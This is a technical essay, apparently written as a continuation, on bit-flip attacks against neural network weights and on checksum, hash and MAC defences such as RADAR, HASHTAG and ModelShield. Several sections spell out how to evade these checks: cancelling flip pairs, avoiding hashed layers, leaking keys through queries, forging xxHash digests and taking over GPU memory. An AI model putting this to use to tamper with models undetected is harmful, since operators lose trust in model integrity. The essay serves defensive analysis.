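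The roughly 4% of flips that go undetected on ResNet-18 may come from the 87 in 1,000 that did not hit a sign bit. After the sign bit, flipping b6 changes a weight the most, and the two-bit check misses half of lone b6 flips. If all 87 were b6 flips, the check should miss 43 or 44 flips in 1,000. The 96.1% detection rate that Li and colleagues report means it missed 39, well within the expected scatter. If all 87 were b5 flips, it would miss about 65. The b6 explanation also fits the nearly flat detection rate across group sizes, since a lone b6 flip is equally hard to detect in a large group and a small one. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues don't break down the 87 by position. Running the same attacks with the third check bit, S_C, would settle it, because the check should then detect nearly all the missed flips.

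ResNet-20 needs another explanation, because all 1,000 of its tabulated flips hit sign bits and 2.5% still escaped at G = 8. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) compared the number of flips with the number of changed bits in 20 attacks on 8-bit networks of this family, and the two matched every time, so the attack probably did not undo its own flips by hitting the same bit twice. That leaves pairs of flips that shared a group and cancelled out.

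RADAR can miss some flips and still detect the attack, since one flagged group is enough to show that the weights have changed. An attack with an odd number of sign-bit flips always triggers a flag, because at least one group must contain an odd number of them. Missed flips matter mainly for repair. RADAR zeroes only the groups it flags, so flips in other groups stay in the model.

In *Crossfire*, Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues (2025) saw this difference when they reran RADAR with G = 16 on graph neural networks that predicted the properties of molecules. RADAR detected nearly every attack, but under an attack designed for such networks it found fewer than 90% of the individual flips. They tested up to 55 flips, which form 1,485 pairs, compared with 45 pairs for ten flips, so more pairs should share a group.

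Li and colleagues also report a much smaller miss rate, from a simulation that flipped ten random sign bits in a layer of 512 weights and repeated this a million times. The miss rate was 10⁻⁵ for groups of 32 and 10⁻⁶ for groups of 16. These rates fit the chance that *no* group raises an alarm, which for random key bits is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ for G = 32 and a little under 10⁻⁶ for G = 16. They can't be miss rates for individual flips, because with G = 32 the layer has only 16 groups. Ten flips then form nearly three pairs that share a group on average, and most rounds will have at least one pair that cancels. The simulated rate for groups of 16 rests on about one miss in a million rounds.

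Li and colleagues conclude from this that full-sized networks face an even smaller risk. This is true for ten randomly placed flips, but an attacker who wants to stay hidden would use two carefully placed ones.

### Attackers who know about the checksum

Li and colleagues tested one such attacker on ResNet-20. It made the usual ten flips and ten more in the opposite direction, each meant to cancel one of the first ten. The detection rate dropped sharply without interleaving. Interleaving kept the rate close to that for the ordinary attack, because the two flips in a pair usually fell in different groups, where each counts as a single flip.

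This shows that interleaving works against an attacker who assumes that groups are runs of neighbouring weights. Li and colleagues did not test an attacker who has guessed the distance.

The second informed attacker avoids sign bits and makes about 30 flips of b6 instead. The two-bit check with a secret mask misses each lone flip half the time, so the chance that it misses all 30 is about one in a billion. The operator would almost certainly get an alarm, but about 15 of the flips would go undetected and stay in the model unless the third check bit were added.

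Flips in lower bits are harder to detect. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* argues that its attack could bypass RADAR by leaving sign bits alone, though it did not test this. The attack plants a backdoor, so the model works normally until an input carries a particular pattern. On ResNet-20 it needed only ten flips when it could flip any bit. If ten flips of b4 were enough, which nobody has shown, the two-bit check would have a 1/8 chance of catching each one, and would miss all ten about a quarter of the time. A secret mask can't help, because the check discards the bits of the sum that changed.

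### How secret are the secrets?

Li and colleagues consider a 16-bit key sufficient, though it has only 65,536 possible values and cryptographic keys are commonly 128 bits long. A short key is weak only if the attacker can check guesses, which an attacker who could read the reference values would be able to do. Each group's two check bits rule out about three quarters of the remaining keys, so a dozen groups would normally identify the right one, and a computer could try all 65,536 keys on a dozen groups in a few seconds at most. RADAR's trusted storage must therefore prevent the attacker from reading the reference values as well as changing them, whereas a cryptographic hash's reference value can be public.

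The key's repetition is a worse problem than its length. Li and colleagues' published algorithm takes the next key bit for every weight, but a group has 512 weights and the key has 16 bits. They don't say what happens after the sixteenth weight. The simplest reading is that the key starts again, so each key bit governs 32 weights in the group and any two weights 16 places apart share a key bit.

An attacker who knows the grouping and the key length can then defeat the mask without knowing the key. Two opposite sign-bit flips on weights 16 places apart in a group cancel under every key, because the check either adds both weights or subtracts both. The mask still protects against most accidental pairs, because they fall under different key bits.

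That leaves the interleaving distance, which Li and colleagues suggest keeping secret and changing from layer to layer. It is a single number, and their paper gives the value they used. Even a randomly chosen distance has few possible values in a small layer. Several layers of ResNet-18 have 36,864 weights, or 72 groups of 512, so an evenly spaced group fits only if the distance is at most 72.

A regular pattern also lets one guess cover several distances. Changes to two weights are certain to cancel only if the weights are a multiple of 16 places apart in the group, which makes their separation in the layer a multiple of 16 times the interleaving distance. Two weights 6,720 positions apart meet this condition for as many as ten of the 71 possible distances above 1, because 6,720 is 16 × 420 and 420 has many divisors. This gives an attacker about a one-in-seven chance, which is poor if an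 alarm would expose them but still far higher than a secret should allow.

RADAR's repair may leak its secret key. If the system zeroes a flagged group and keeps running without alerting anyone, an attacker who can query the model may notice the change and learn that a test pair of bit flips did not cancel in the checksum. The attacker only needs to know which key bits are equal, so 15 successful tests would reveal everything useful about a repeating 16-bit key. An operator can prevent this by stopping the model at the first alarm.

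Both secrets are easy to strengthen. A generator seeded with a long key can supply a fresh mask bit for every weight, and a keyed random shuffle, as *SANAI* uses, can replace the fixed interleaving distance. An attacker who flips two sign bits in a layer then escapes detection only if the two weights share a group and their mask bits make the flips cancel. In ResNet-18's largest layers, with 4,608 groups each, that happens about once in 9,000 attempts. The chance is 0.7% in a layer with 72 groups and nearly 3% in the first layer, which has 19.

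The protection is thus weakest in the small early layers that attacks tend to target, because the whole model uses one group size. Using groups of 16 in the first layer alone lowers the chance of an unnoticed pair there to below 0.1%, and the check bits for that layer take up only 147 bytes.

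## Is a short hash of the most vulnerable layers enough?

RADAR checks every layer but keeps only two bits for each group of weights. HASHTAG, which Javaheripi and Koushanfar published in the same year, checks only the few layers that an attack is most likely to hit, using one 8-bit hash over all the weights in each. After a mismatch, the operator reloads the model from a clean copy.

An 8-bit hash is enough to reveal nearly any change to the layer it covers, but it is much less certain that an attacker will change one of the hashed layers.

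### One byte per layer

HASHTAG uses the Pearson hash, a simple function that reads its input one byte at a time, which suits 8-bit weights. The function needs a table T that lists the numbers 0 to 255 in random order, each exactly once. It keeps a running value h, and for each weight x_n it computes

h_n = T(h_(n−1) XOR x_n)

XOR compares two binary numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The operator feeds in the weights in a secret order, and the running value after the last weight is the hash of the layer.

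A toy version with 3-bit numbers is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose T is this table:

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 |

The layer has four weights, 1, 6, 4 and 2, and the running value starts at 0. The first step gives T(0 XOR 1) = T(1) = 2, the next gives T(2 XOR 6) = T(4) = 3, and two more steps give 4 and then 1, which is the reference value. An attacker now flips the top bits of some weights:

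| Top bits flipped | Weights | Running values | Hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 6, 4, 2 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 1 | matches |
| First weight | 5, 6, 4, 2 | 6, 5, 2, 5 | 5 | detected |
| First and third | 5, 6, 0, 2 | 6, 5, 6, 3 | 3 | detected |
| First and second | 5, 2, 4, 2 | 6, 3, 4, 1 | 1 | missed |

A change to one weight always changes the hash, no matter how many of its bits change. The running value is still correct when the changed weight arrives, so XOR with that weight gives a different result than the original weight would have. T turns different inputs into different outputs, because no number appears in it twice, so the new running value is wrong. The remaining weights are intact, and at each of them XOR with the same weight and then T keep the wrong value different from the correct one, so the final hash is also wrong.

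With two changed weights, the second can undo the effect of the first. Call the running value just before the second changed weight h in the clean model and h′ in the tampered one. The hash recovers only if

h′ XOR x′ = h XOR x

where x is the original second weight and x′ the changed one. Exactly one value of x′ satisfies this equation. In the toy example, the first flip leaves a running value of 6 instead of 2, so the second weight would have to become 2, and flipping its top bit happens to do just that.

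A changed 8-bit weight can take 255 values, so a random second change goes undetected with probability 1/255, or about 0.4%. This probability approaches 1/256 as the number of changed weights grows. When Javaheripi and Koushanfar randomly changed between 2 and 16 values in a stream of 1,000, the share of changes that went undetected converged to 0.4% in every case.

Real attacks don't change weights at random. Flipping the sign bit, for example, always turns x into x XOR 128, so two sign-bit flips cancel only if h and h′ differ by exactly that one bit when the second flipped weight is hashed. Because T is random, the 255 possible differences are about equally likely, and the probability of cancelling is again about 1/255. An ordinary byte sum also keeps eight bits but misses every pair of sign-bit flips.

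HASHTAG's detection rate is at least 1 − (1/256)^l, where l is the number of attacked layers with more than one changed weight. For a single layer, this is 99.6%. Javaheripi and Koushanfar give the lower bound as (1/256)^l, but that is the probability of missing the attack, since all l hashes would have to match by accident. As a bound on detection, it would be only 0.4% for one layer and even lower for two.

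The formula needs a second correction, because l can count only the hashed layers that the attacker changes. If the attacker changes none of them, l is 0 and the formula gives a miss probability of 1. HASHTAG's "provable" guarantee therefore does not cover the unhashed layers.

Checking more often doesn't catch a missed change, because the same tampered weights produce the same hash every time, unless the operator changes the table or the order of the weights and computes a new reference value from clean weights. In the toy example, feeding in the weights backwards gives a reference value of 5, while the pair of flips that escaped before now gives 7 and is detected. Adding a second hash with a different table also helps, lowering the miss probability to about one in 65,000.

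The order has to stay secret because an attacker who knew both it and the table could test a few hundred pairs of flips on a private copy and expect to find one that leaves the hash unchanged. Javaheripi and Koushanfar rely on the order to prevent this even if the table leaks. Their example order goes through a convolutional layer's weights one dimension at a time. The weights have four dimensions, so there are only 24 such orders. A full random shuffle would be much harder to guess.

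### Choosing the layers

To rank the layers, Javaheripi and Koushanfar estimate how much the model's error would grow if an attacker reversed the sign of each weight. Turning a weight p into −p changes it by 2p, so the error changes by about 2p times the gradient. Squaring this and dropping the constant gives the score

S(p) = (p × gradient)²

One backward pass through the network, as in training, computes all the gradients. The ranking uses 20 examples per class from the training set and needs their labels to measure error, although the paper claims that calibration needs no labelled data.

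A layer's score is the average of its five highest weight scores. In their ResNet attacks, no layer received more than about five flips on average. Five doesn't suit every network. VGG11, another image classifier they tested, took 90 flips on average and has 11 layers, so its most heavily hit layer must have received at least eight.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes a sign-bit flip reverses a weight's sign, but in an 8-bit integer the flip moves every weight by 128 steps, whatever its value. If weights of 5 and 100 have the same gradient, the formula scores the larger one 400 times higher, even though the flips would do about equal damage. Progressive bit search mostly targets small weights, to which the formula gives low scores. Multiplying the gradient by the actual change would be more accurate and no slower. The formula suits floating-point models better, because flipping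 the sign bit there does turn w into −w.

The ranking still worked reasonably well. In ResNet-20, the two layers with the highest scores also received most of the flips. A layer with large gradients probably ranks high under either formula, especially when only its top five weights count.

### What the detection rates count

Javaheripi and Koushanfar ran progressive bit search 50 times on each of six networks, using a different random seed each time and stopping each run when accuracy fell to chance. They counted an attack as detected if at least one hash failed to match.

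| Network | Test images | Layers | Average flips per attack | Hashed layers needed to detect every attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 11 | 90 | 1 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 8 | 25 | 1 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 21 | 8 | 2 |
| ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 37 | 9 | 3 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 53 | 3 | 5 |

MobileNetV2 was the hardest case, since an attack that needs only three flips gives the check few chances to notice one. With three hashed layers, the detection rate was 96.2%. (Fifty attacks can only give multiples of 2%, so the number of runs behind this figure must have been slightly different.)

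The last column makes the method look slightly better than it is, because it gives the smallest number of layers that caught these particular attacks, whereas an operator has to choose the number beforehand. Even without that problem, catching 50 attacks out of 50 is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6%.

*Concurrent weight encoding-based detection for bit-flip attack on neural network accelerators*, by Qi Liu, Wujie Wen and Yanzhi Wang, proposed a check focused on sensitive weights a year before HASHTAG. According to a later paper that Liu and Wen co-wrote, the detector trains a very small neural network on weights from a few of the most sensitive layers to produce a secret key. At run time it derives the key again from the same weights and compares the two keys.

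Javaheripi and Koushanfar compared HASHTAG with both this detector and RADAR, using the best results from the original papers:

| Network | Check | What the percentage counts | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Weight encoding | Attacked models | 96% | 12% |
| ResNet-20 | HASHTAG, 2 layers | Attacked models | 100% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | RADAR | Single flips | 97.5% | 0% |
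| ResNet-20 | HASHTAG, 8 layers | Single flips | 100% | 0% |
| ResNet-18 | RADAR | Single flips | 96.2% | 0% |
| ResNet-18 | HASHTAG, 7 layers | Single flips | 100% | 0% |
| ResNet-34 | Weight encoding | Attacked models | 100% | 4% |
| ResNet-34 | HASHTAG, 3 layers | Attacked models | 100% | 0% |
| MobileNetV2 | Weight encoding | Attacked models | 100% | 6% |
| MobileNetV2 | HASHTAG, 5 layers | Attacked models | 100% | 0% |

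RADAR needs to flag only one group of weights to reveal an attack, so it would probably also detect close to 100% of attacked models.

HASHTAG can't count flips, because a wrong hash byte shows only that the layer has changed. For the comparison with RADAR, Javaheripi and Koushanfar hashed more layers until they covered every flip. The attack flipped no bits in the layers left unhashed, 12 in ResNet-20 and 14 in ResNet-18.

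The false-alarm rates may not be comparable either. HASHTAG's rate is zero by construction, because a hash of unchanged weights never changes. The weight-encoding detector is meant to distinguish attacks from harmless random flips. If its false alarms came from models with such flips, HASHTAG would also have flagged any of those models with a flip in a hashed layer. Flagging them would be correct for an operator who wants to know whether the weights are intact.

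### Attackers who avoid the hashed layers

HASHTAG's threat model assumes the attacker knows the hash algorithm and which layers it covers, but the experiments run the standard attack, which doesn't use that knowledge. An attacker who knows which layers are hashed can leave them out of the search, a trivial change to the attack, and the hashes will then match every time. Javaheripi and Koushanfar reason that an attacker who doesn't know the secret order can't preserve the hashes and will therefore attack as usual, but the attacker doesn't need the secret order to change only unhashed layers.

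*Safeguarding the Intelligence of Neural Networks with Built-in Light-weight Integrity MArks (LIMA)*, by Hosseini, Liu and colleagues, later raised this objection too, stating that an attacker can bypass the weight-encoding detector simply by injecting faults into the unprotected layers. Its co-authors include Liu and Wen, two of the three people who developed the detector. Liu and Wen also co-wrote *NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023), which reports three runs of the attack with different input data. Each run concentrated on a few layers, but no layer received a flip in all three. A check on any single layer would therefore have missed at least one run, even though none of the attackers was trying to avoid it.

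*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how much an attacker loses by avoiding the protected layers. It studies models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The researchers removed the protected weights from the attacker's options and rebuilt the attack from the rest. They didn't run a hash or any other check, so in effect they assumed that the check is perfect and that the attacker knows exactly what it covers.

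For OpenVLA-OFT, a model with seven billion parameters, they measured how many flips it took to push the robot's movements far from the correct ones:

| Weights the attacker must avoid | Share of weights | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3 |
| The output layer that produces the movements (the action head) | 2.3% | 3 |
| The action head and layer 1 | 5.3% | 100 |
| Layers 0 to 5 | 20.6% | 100 |

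Protecting only the action head achieved nothing, because the attack moved to layer 1 and needed just as few flips. Protecting layer 1 as well raised the number of flips needed about 33-fold. That factor is uncertain, because the main experiments used 3, 10 and 100 flips and the true threshold may be well below 100. Protecting four times as many weights in layers 0 to 5 gave no further improvement.

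Gao and colleagues also counted how often a simulated robot completed its task, over 30 trials per setting. The clean model succeeded 90% of the time, and three flips cut that to zero. When only layer 1, which holds 3.1% of the weights, was protected, the robot succeeded in 80% of trials after three flips, 83% after ten and 60% after 100. Protecting a random 3% of the weights instead left a success rate of only 10% after three flips.

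These results support the idea of ranking layers, but not HASHTAG's claim to detect attacks by informed attackers. All the flips in the rebuilt attack lie outside the protected set, so the check would still pass after 100 flips, when the robot fails 40% of its tasks instead of 10%. Partial protection makes the attack harder, but how much harder is unclear. Most earlier attacks on graphics cards could not have caused 100 flips, but GPUThor may be able to.

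The gain also depends on the type of model. π0, a robot model that refines each movement over ten steps, takes about 100 bit flips to disable even without protection. When Gao and colleagues protected 14% of the part that generates its movements, the attack still succeeded by targeting other weights.

Nobody seems to have published the same test for HASHTAG's own six networks, though it would be easy to hash the top-ranked layers, exclude them from progressive bit search, and count the flips. The 50 attacks on ResNet-20 hit more than the two layers that HASHTAG needs there, so an attacker who avoided those two would still have targets that the ordinary search had selected. *SANAI* sets a better standard for evaluation because its attacker searches for the flips that do the most damage after the defence has corrected the weights. No set of sign-bit flips made the corrected model worse than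 the clean one.

### Small tensors and planted decoys

A partial check can also leave out biases, the constants that a layer adds to its output. HASHTAG's ranking includes them, but the paper's description of what goes into the hash covers only the weights. Quantized models often store biases with more bits than weights, so one flip can change them much more. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) measured the effect of single random flips in six image classifiers. The expected squared change in the output was 65 to 12,000 times larger for a flip in a typical bias tensor than for one in a typical tensor of integer weights. To exploit this, an attacker needs to know only where the biases are, not any parameter values.

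Biases use very little memory, so a partial check should cover them in every layer before the large weight tensors of any layer. The Pearson hash reads bytes, so it can process the biases without conversion.

In *NeuroPots*, Liu and colleagues plant decoy weights for the attack to target, rather than predicting where it will land. They multiply the output of a few neurons by a factor such as 2 and divide the weights applied to this output by the same factor. The model computes nearly the same results, but with a factor of 2, the gradients of those weights double, and so does the damage from flipping one. Progressive bit search therefore tends to select the decoys, which a simple checksum guards.

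The check caught every attack in most of the experiments, including those where the attacker knew the method but not the locations of the decoys. Checking randomly chosen neurons caught more than 90% of attacks only when at least half of the neurons were checked. The decoys also made the model more fragile. An attack that flips one bit per memory page needed 16 flips on average to disable the ordinary ResNet-20, but only five to disable the version with decoys.

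An attacker who knows where the decoys are can avoid them, just as with hashed layers. Liu and colleagues therefore combine the decoys with neurons that they make less sensitive, so that avoiding the decoys takes more flips. In one test, an attacker with full knowledge needed 17.6 times as many flips as against the original model. As with the robot models, this makes the attack harder but does not detect it.

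### Covering every layer

*AccHashtag* (Javaheripi, Chang and Koushanfar, 2022), the later version of HASHTAG, adds a dedicated circuit on a reprogrammable chip (an FPGA) that computes the hashes while the network runs. It doesn't close the gap, because it still hashes only the layers that it ranks as most vulnerable.

Hashing every layer would take little storage. HASHTAG needs 257 bytes for each hashed layer, 256 for the table and one for the hash, so covering all 20 layers of ResNet-20 would take about 5 kilobytes, less than RADAR's 8.2. Sharing one table among the layers would cut this to under 300 bytes. The obstacle is time, because the check has to read every weight and each step of a Pearson hash needs the result of the previous step. Splitting a layer into several separately hashed pieces would let a processor work on them in parallel and would add one byte of storage per piece.

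LIMA covers every layer without storing any reference values. Hosseini and colleagues adjust the weights slightly before deployment so that, in each group, the top two bits of the sum equal the bottom two. A sum of 21 (00010101) fails this condition, but lowering one weight by 1 gives 20 (00010100), which meets it. Flipping a high bit of one weight usually breaks the match, but a pair of flips that leaves the sum unchanged goes undetected. LIMA, like RADAR, therefore depends on the attacker not knowing how the weights are grouped.

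An operator who can't hash the whole model for every request could also hash a few layers at a time and change the selection. Zeng, a researcher quoted in IT Brew's *This threat is not easily discoverable, and solutions have their limitations* (2025), describes the weakness of this approach: "When you check this weight, the attacker may be attacking another weight". But flipped bits normally stay flipped until someone reloads the model, so a check that eventually reaches every layer will find them. If the system hashes two randomly chosen layers of ResNet-20's 20 for each request, it has a 10% chance of detecting tampering in any one layer at each request and about a 90% chance within 22 requests.

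## When does a weight check need a secret key or a cryptographic hash?

If a check covers every layer, an attacker can evade it only if the tampered weights produce the same check value as the clean ones, or if the attacker changes the stored reference value to match the tampered weights. How difficult the check must make evasion depends on how much control the attacker has over memory.

| What happens to memory | What is enough | Why less is not |
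|---|---|---|
| Random faults flip bits | Any checksum of reasonable length | |
| An attacker picks which weight bits to flip, but cannot read or change the reference value | A checksum with a long secret mask, or a long hash that mixes well | Two chosen flips can cancel in a plain sum |
| The attacker can also flip bits of the reference value | A digest in trusted storage, or a MAC | The attacker may adjust a stored digest to match |
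| The attacker can read and write all of main memory | A cryptographic digest in trusted storage, or a MAC whose key never enters main memory | Anyone can compute the right unkeyed digest for tampered weights, and can use any key left in memory |

Adding a secret key to a check does not by itself make it a MAC. RADAR's key is only 16 bits long, and *SANAI* explicitly describes its keyed repair as fault tolerance with light access control and claims no cryptographic guarantee.

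### What the attacker must be unable to do

A hash function is second-preimage resistant if an attacker who is given some data cannot feasibly find different data with the same digest. It is collision resistant if an attacker cannot feasibly find *any* two different pieces of data with the same digest. *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics* (Rogaway and Shrimpton, 2004) gives seven definitions for these two properties and a third, related one.

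The kind of resistance a hash needs depends on who chose the original weights. An attacker who alters a model in memory has to match the digest of weights that somebody else trained, so the hash needs second-preimage resistance. If the attacker supplies the model, the hash needs collision resistance. Without it, a dishonest contractor could prepare a harmless version and a harmful one with the same digest, get the harmless one approved, and substitute the harmful one later.

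Finding a second preimage for an ideal n-bit hash takes about 2^n tries, but finding a collision takes only about 2^(n/2), because each new candidate can match any earlier one. For a 64-bit digest, that is about four billion candidates, which one computer can easily try. For SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash with a 256-bit digest, a collision takes about 2^128 tries.

Cryptographers define the security of a MAC through a game, which Garg (2026) explains for students in *Message Authentication Codes*. The attacker may ask for the correct code, or tag, for as many messages as it likes. It wins if it produces a valid pair of message and tag that it did not receive. A MAC is secure if every feasible attacker has a negligible chance of winning.

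### A checksum at a secret point

One fast kind of MAC starts from something close to a checksum. It treats the data as the coefficients of a polynomial and computes the polynomial's value at a secret point s:

h(s) = m0 + m1·s + m2·s² + m3·s³ + …

The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime. Take the group of weights from the earlier examples, 12, −7, 30 and 5, and work modulo 257, the smallest prime that keeps all 256 values of an 8-bit weight distinct. With s = 10, the value is

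12 − 7·10 + 30·100 + 5·1,000 = 7,942, which leaves 232 modulo 257.

An attacker now flips the sign bits of 12 and −7, the pair that cancels in a plain sum. The weights become −116 and 121, the total becomes 9,094, and the remainder is 99, so the check detects the change. The flips changed the value by 128·s − 128, which is zero modulo 257 only if s = 1. A plain sum misses them because it is the same polynomial evaluated at s = 1, a value everybody knows.

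Any change to the four weights adds a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 3 to the original polynomial. A nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots in a field, so the change goes undetected for at most 3 of the 257 possible values of s. Changing the weights to 6, 4, 24 and 6 reaches this limit, because it adds (s − 1)(s − 2)(s − 3), which is zero when s is 1, 2 or 3.

In general, the chance that tampering goes undetected is at most the polynomial's degree divided by the size of the field, so the field has to be far larger than the number of coefficients. With 512 weights modulo 257, the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Real MACs of this kind use fields with around 2^128 elements and pack 16 bytes into each coefficient. A gigabyte of weights then becomes 2^26 coefficients, and the bound is 2^−102.

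As Garg stresses, the bound holds only if the attacker fixes the change before learning anything about s. An attacker who knows s can easily find changes that go undetected.

### Why the tag needs a fresh mask

The bare value h(s) gives s away, as the blog post *carter wegman mac* (2024) points out. In the example, an attacker who has downloaded the weights and can read the stored value 232 only has to solve

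12 − 7s + 30s² + 5s³ = 232 (modulo 257)

The solutions for s are 10, 17 and 224. The polynomial (s − 10)(s − 17)(s − 224) is zero at all three, so an attacker doesn't need to know which is right. Adding its coefficients to the weights gives −32, 43, 36 and 6, and the value is still 232.

The remedy is to hide the value of h(m) by adding a secret mask. Bernstein's *Stronger Security Bounds for Wegman-Carter-Shoup Authenticators* analyses tags of the form h(m) + f(n), where n is a nonce, a number that the system uses only once, and f is a secret function that turns n into a random-looking mask. With a mask of 100, the tag in the example becomes 75. For every possible s, some mask would produce 75, so the attacker learns nothing about s from the tag.

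Each tag needs a fresh mask. If two tags share a mask, an attacker can subtract one from the other to remove it, which leaves the difference of two polynomials with known coefficients. Solving that equation narrows s to a few candidates. For weights, a block's address and the model's version number can together serve as the nonce. An operator who loads a new model at the old addresses must then raise the version number or change the key. Garg's version avoids nonces by passing the polynomial's value through a keyed function that behaves like a random one.

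The construction is fast because very little of it is cryptography. *Bucket Hashing and its Application to Fast Message Authentication* describes the same two steps, in which a simple non-cryptographic operation shrinks the data and encryption then handles only the short result. HMAC, the best-known alternative, runs a cryptographic hash over the key and all of the data, then hashes the result with the key again.

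### Short values and repeated tries

Even a perfect MAC fails if its tag is short and the attacker can keep guessing. According to NIST's draft *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2024), an attacker who makes 2^t guesses at a λ-bit tag succeeds with probability 2^(t−λ). Guessing a 2-bit tag therefore takes about four tries, and an 8-bit tag about 256. At one try per second, 256 tries take a little over four minutes, whereas the 2^32 tries for a 32-bit tag take 136 years.

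Each failed attempt to tamper with the weights raises an alarm. If the system then reloads clean weights and keeps the same key, the attacker can try again for as long as time allows. An attacker who can see the alarms also learns which change passed and can repeat it until the key changes. An attacker who cannot see them may still succeed by luck, but has to guess which attempts worked.

NIST requires tags of at least 32 bits and advises a careful risk analysis before anyone uses fewer than 64. Systems with shortened tags must also set a maximum number of failed verifications, after which they stop using the key. The draft's example allows 2^24 failures, about 17 million, for a 64-bit tag and an acceptable forgery chance of 2^−40. An operator checking weights can set the limit far lower, since healthy memory should almost never produce a mismatch. Changing the key after every mismatch seems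 sensible.

Longer tags take up little storage when each layer has only one. Eight-byte tags for ResNet-20's 20 layers take up 160 bytes in total, less than the table that HASHTAG stores for a single layer.

### ModelShield's case for digests in ordinary memory

ModelShield is a software check that does without both a key and trusted storage. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *ModelShield*, hash every layer after each inference, before the answer goes back to the user, and keep the reference digests in ordinary memory beside the weights. They see the obvious objection, that an attacker could alter the digests too. Keeping a key on the chip would answer it but would require new hardware, so they argue instead that Rowhammer is too crude a tool:

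1. A memory cell flips in one direction only, either from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. An attacker therefore cannot restore a weight after the inference and before the check.
2. All cells in a memory row flip in the same direction, and a digest fits inside one row.
3. Changing one input bit of a good hash changes about half of the digest's bits, some upward and some downward. One-way flips therefore cannot turn the old digest into the new one, except with a probability that they put at 1 in 2^127 for SHA-256.
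4. This reasoning needs a hash that mixes well, but not one that resists collisions. A fast non-cryptographic hash such as the 64-bit version of xxHash is therefore enough.

The claims about the direction of bit flips rest on studies from 2014 and 2019, and newer measurements contradict them. Luo, Yüksel and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance*, hammered 96 DDR4 memory chips from the three major manufacturers, filling the victim rows once with zeros and once with ones. The same row always showed flips in both directions. Flips from 0 to 1 appeared first, after about a quarter fewer activations, but with prolonged hammering, flips from 1 to 0 became twice as common.

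The claim that a flip is permanent also looks doubtful. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) reports that the direction of a flip depends on which neighbouring row the attacker hammers. Because of the cell layout, hammering one neighbour drives electrons into a given cell and hammering the other pulls them out. If hammering the row above flips a bit from 0 to 1, hammering the row below flips it from 1 to 0. In principle an attacker could damage a weight by hammering one row and restore it by hammering the other, though nobody has shown this against a running model.

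Both experiments used processor memory, whereas ModelShield runs on graphics cards, for which there is little evidence. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues list the directions of eight flips on an RTX A6000. Six went from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, and one memory bank produced both kinds. They suspect that the bank contains regions with different types of cell, so each row might still contain only one type, but eight flips are too few to tell.

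The scarcity of weak cells is a better reason to think Rowhammer is unlikely to forge a stored digest. The attacker would need a weak cell at nearly every position that has to change, all within a few bytes. This argument still holds under the newer measurements, but it grows weaker as attacks such as GPUThor find more weak cells.

### Is xxHash enough?

Replacing SHA-256 with xxHash weakens the argument even if every claim about Rowhammer is true. The figure of 1 in 2^127 comes mostly from the length of the digest, since each of its roughly 128 ones has to stay a one. A 64-bit digest has about 32 ones, so the chance rises to about 1 in 2^32 per attempt. An attacker with a copy of the model can make those attempts offline and try only the most promising one on the real machine. Four billion short hash calculations take minutes. The chosen digest would still need some 16 particular cells to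 flip, so the protection again depends on flippable cells being scarce.

Guo, Liu and colleagues are right that collision resistance is unnecessary when the attacker did not choose the original weights. But they also drop second-preimage resistance. The developers of xxHash warn against using it wherever an attacker "chooses the input and profits from a collision". The project's maintainer, replying to hiqbn (2019) in *Any known xxhash collision so far?*, wrote that users must assume that others can produce collisions on demand.

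A secret starting value, or seed, does not help much. *From hash to Cryptographic hash* (2014), a repost of an answer on a cryptography forum, states that someone who knows neither the seed nor any other secret can alter a message and keep its xxHash value with probability one half. The arithmetic of the 64-bit version shows how:

1. The function reads 8-byte words and adds each one, multiplied by an odd constant, to a running value. It then rotates the 64 bits of that value by 31 places and multiplies by another odd constant.
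2. The attacker flips the top bit of one word. If the weights are 8-bit integers, this is the sign bit of every eighth weight's position, so one weight jumps by 128.
3. Multiplying by an odd constant leaves this as a change to the top bit alone. The rotation moves it to bit 30, and the last multiplication turns it into a fixed number, which the change has either added or subtracted.
4. The attacker changes the next word that feeds the same running value, 32 bytes further on, by an amount that cancels this number. All later steps then proceed as before, and the digest matches.

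The seed hides only whether an attacker must add or subtract. ModelShield has no secret seed, so an attacker can work out the sign and succeed every time. The second change alters about 17 specific bits of one word, which is far beyond what Rowhammer can do but easy for anyone who can write to memory.

xxHash is therefore a reasonable choice against random faults, and against attacks that take no account of the check. Those are the only attacks that Guo, Liu and colleagues tested. The temptation to use it more widely comes from speed. On one processor core, xxHash's developers measured 19.4 gigabytes per second for the 64-bit version, against 1.1 for the cryptographic hash BLAKE2, and in ModelShield's tests SHA-256 took longer than the inference itself. A polynomial MAC offers a way out, because it needs only additions and multiplications and many threads can share the work. It does need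 a place to keep its key.

### When bit flips become control of memory

ModelShield's reasoning covers only attackers who can do nothing but flip bits. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed, on an RTX A6000 with error correction off, that bit flips can let an ordinary program read or write anything in the GPU's memory. The program arranges for one of the GPU's page tables, which record who may access which memory, to be stored on a weak memory cell. A flip there redirects one of the program's own entries to another page table, which lets the program edit its own permissions.

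Such an attacker can write new weights and then write their correct digest beside them, so the direction of flips no longer matters. Lin and colleagues also stole private keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library that keeps them in GPU memory while it works, and a MAC key or RADAR's mask stored there would be just as exposed.

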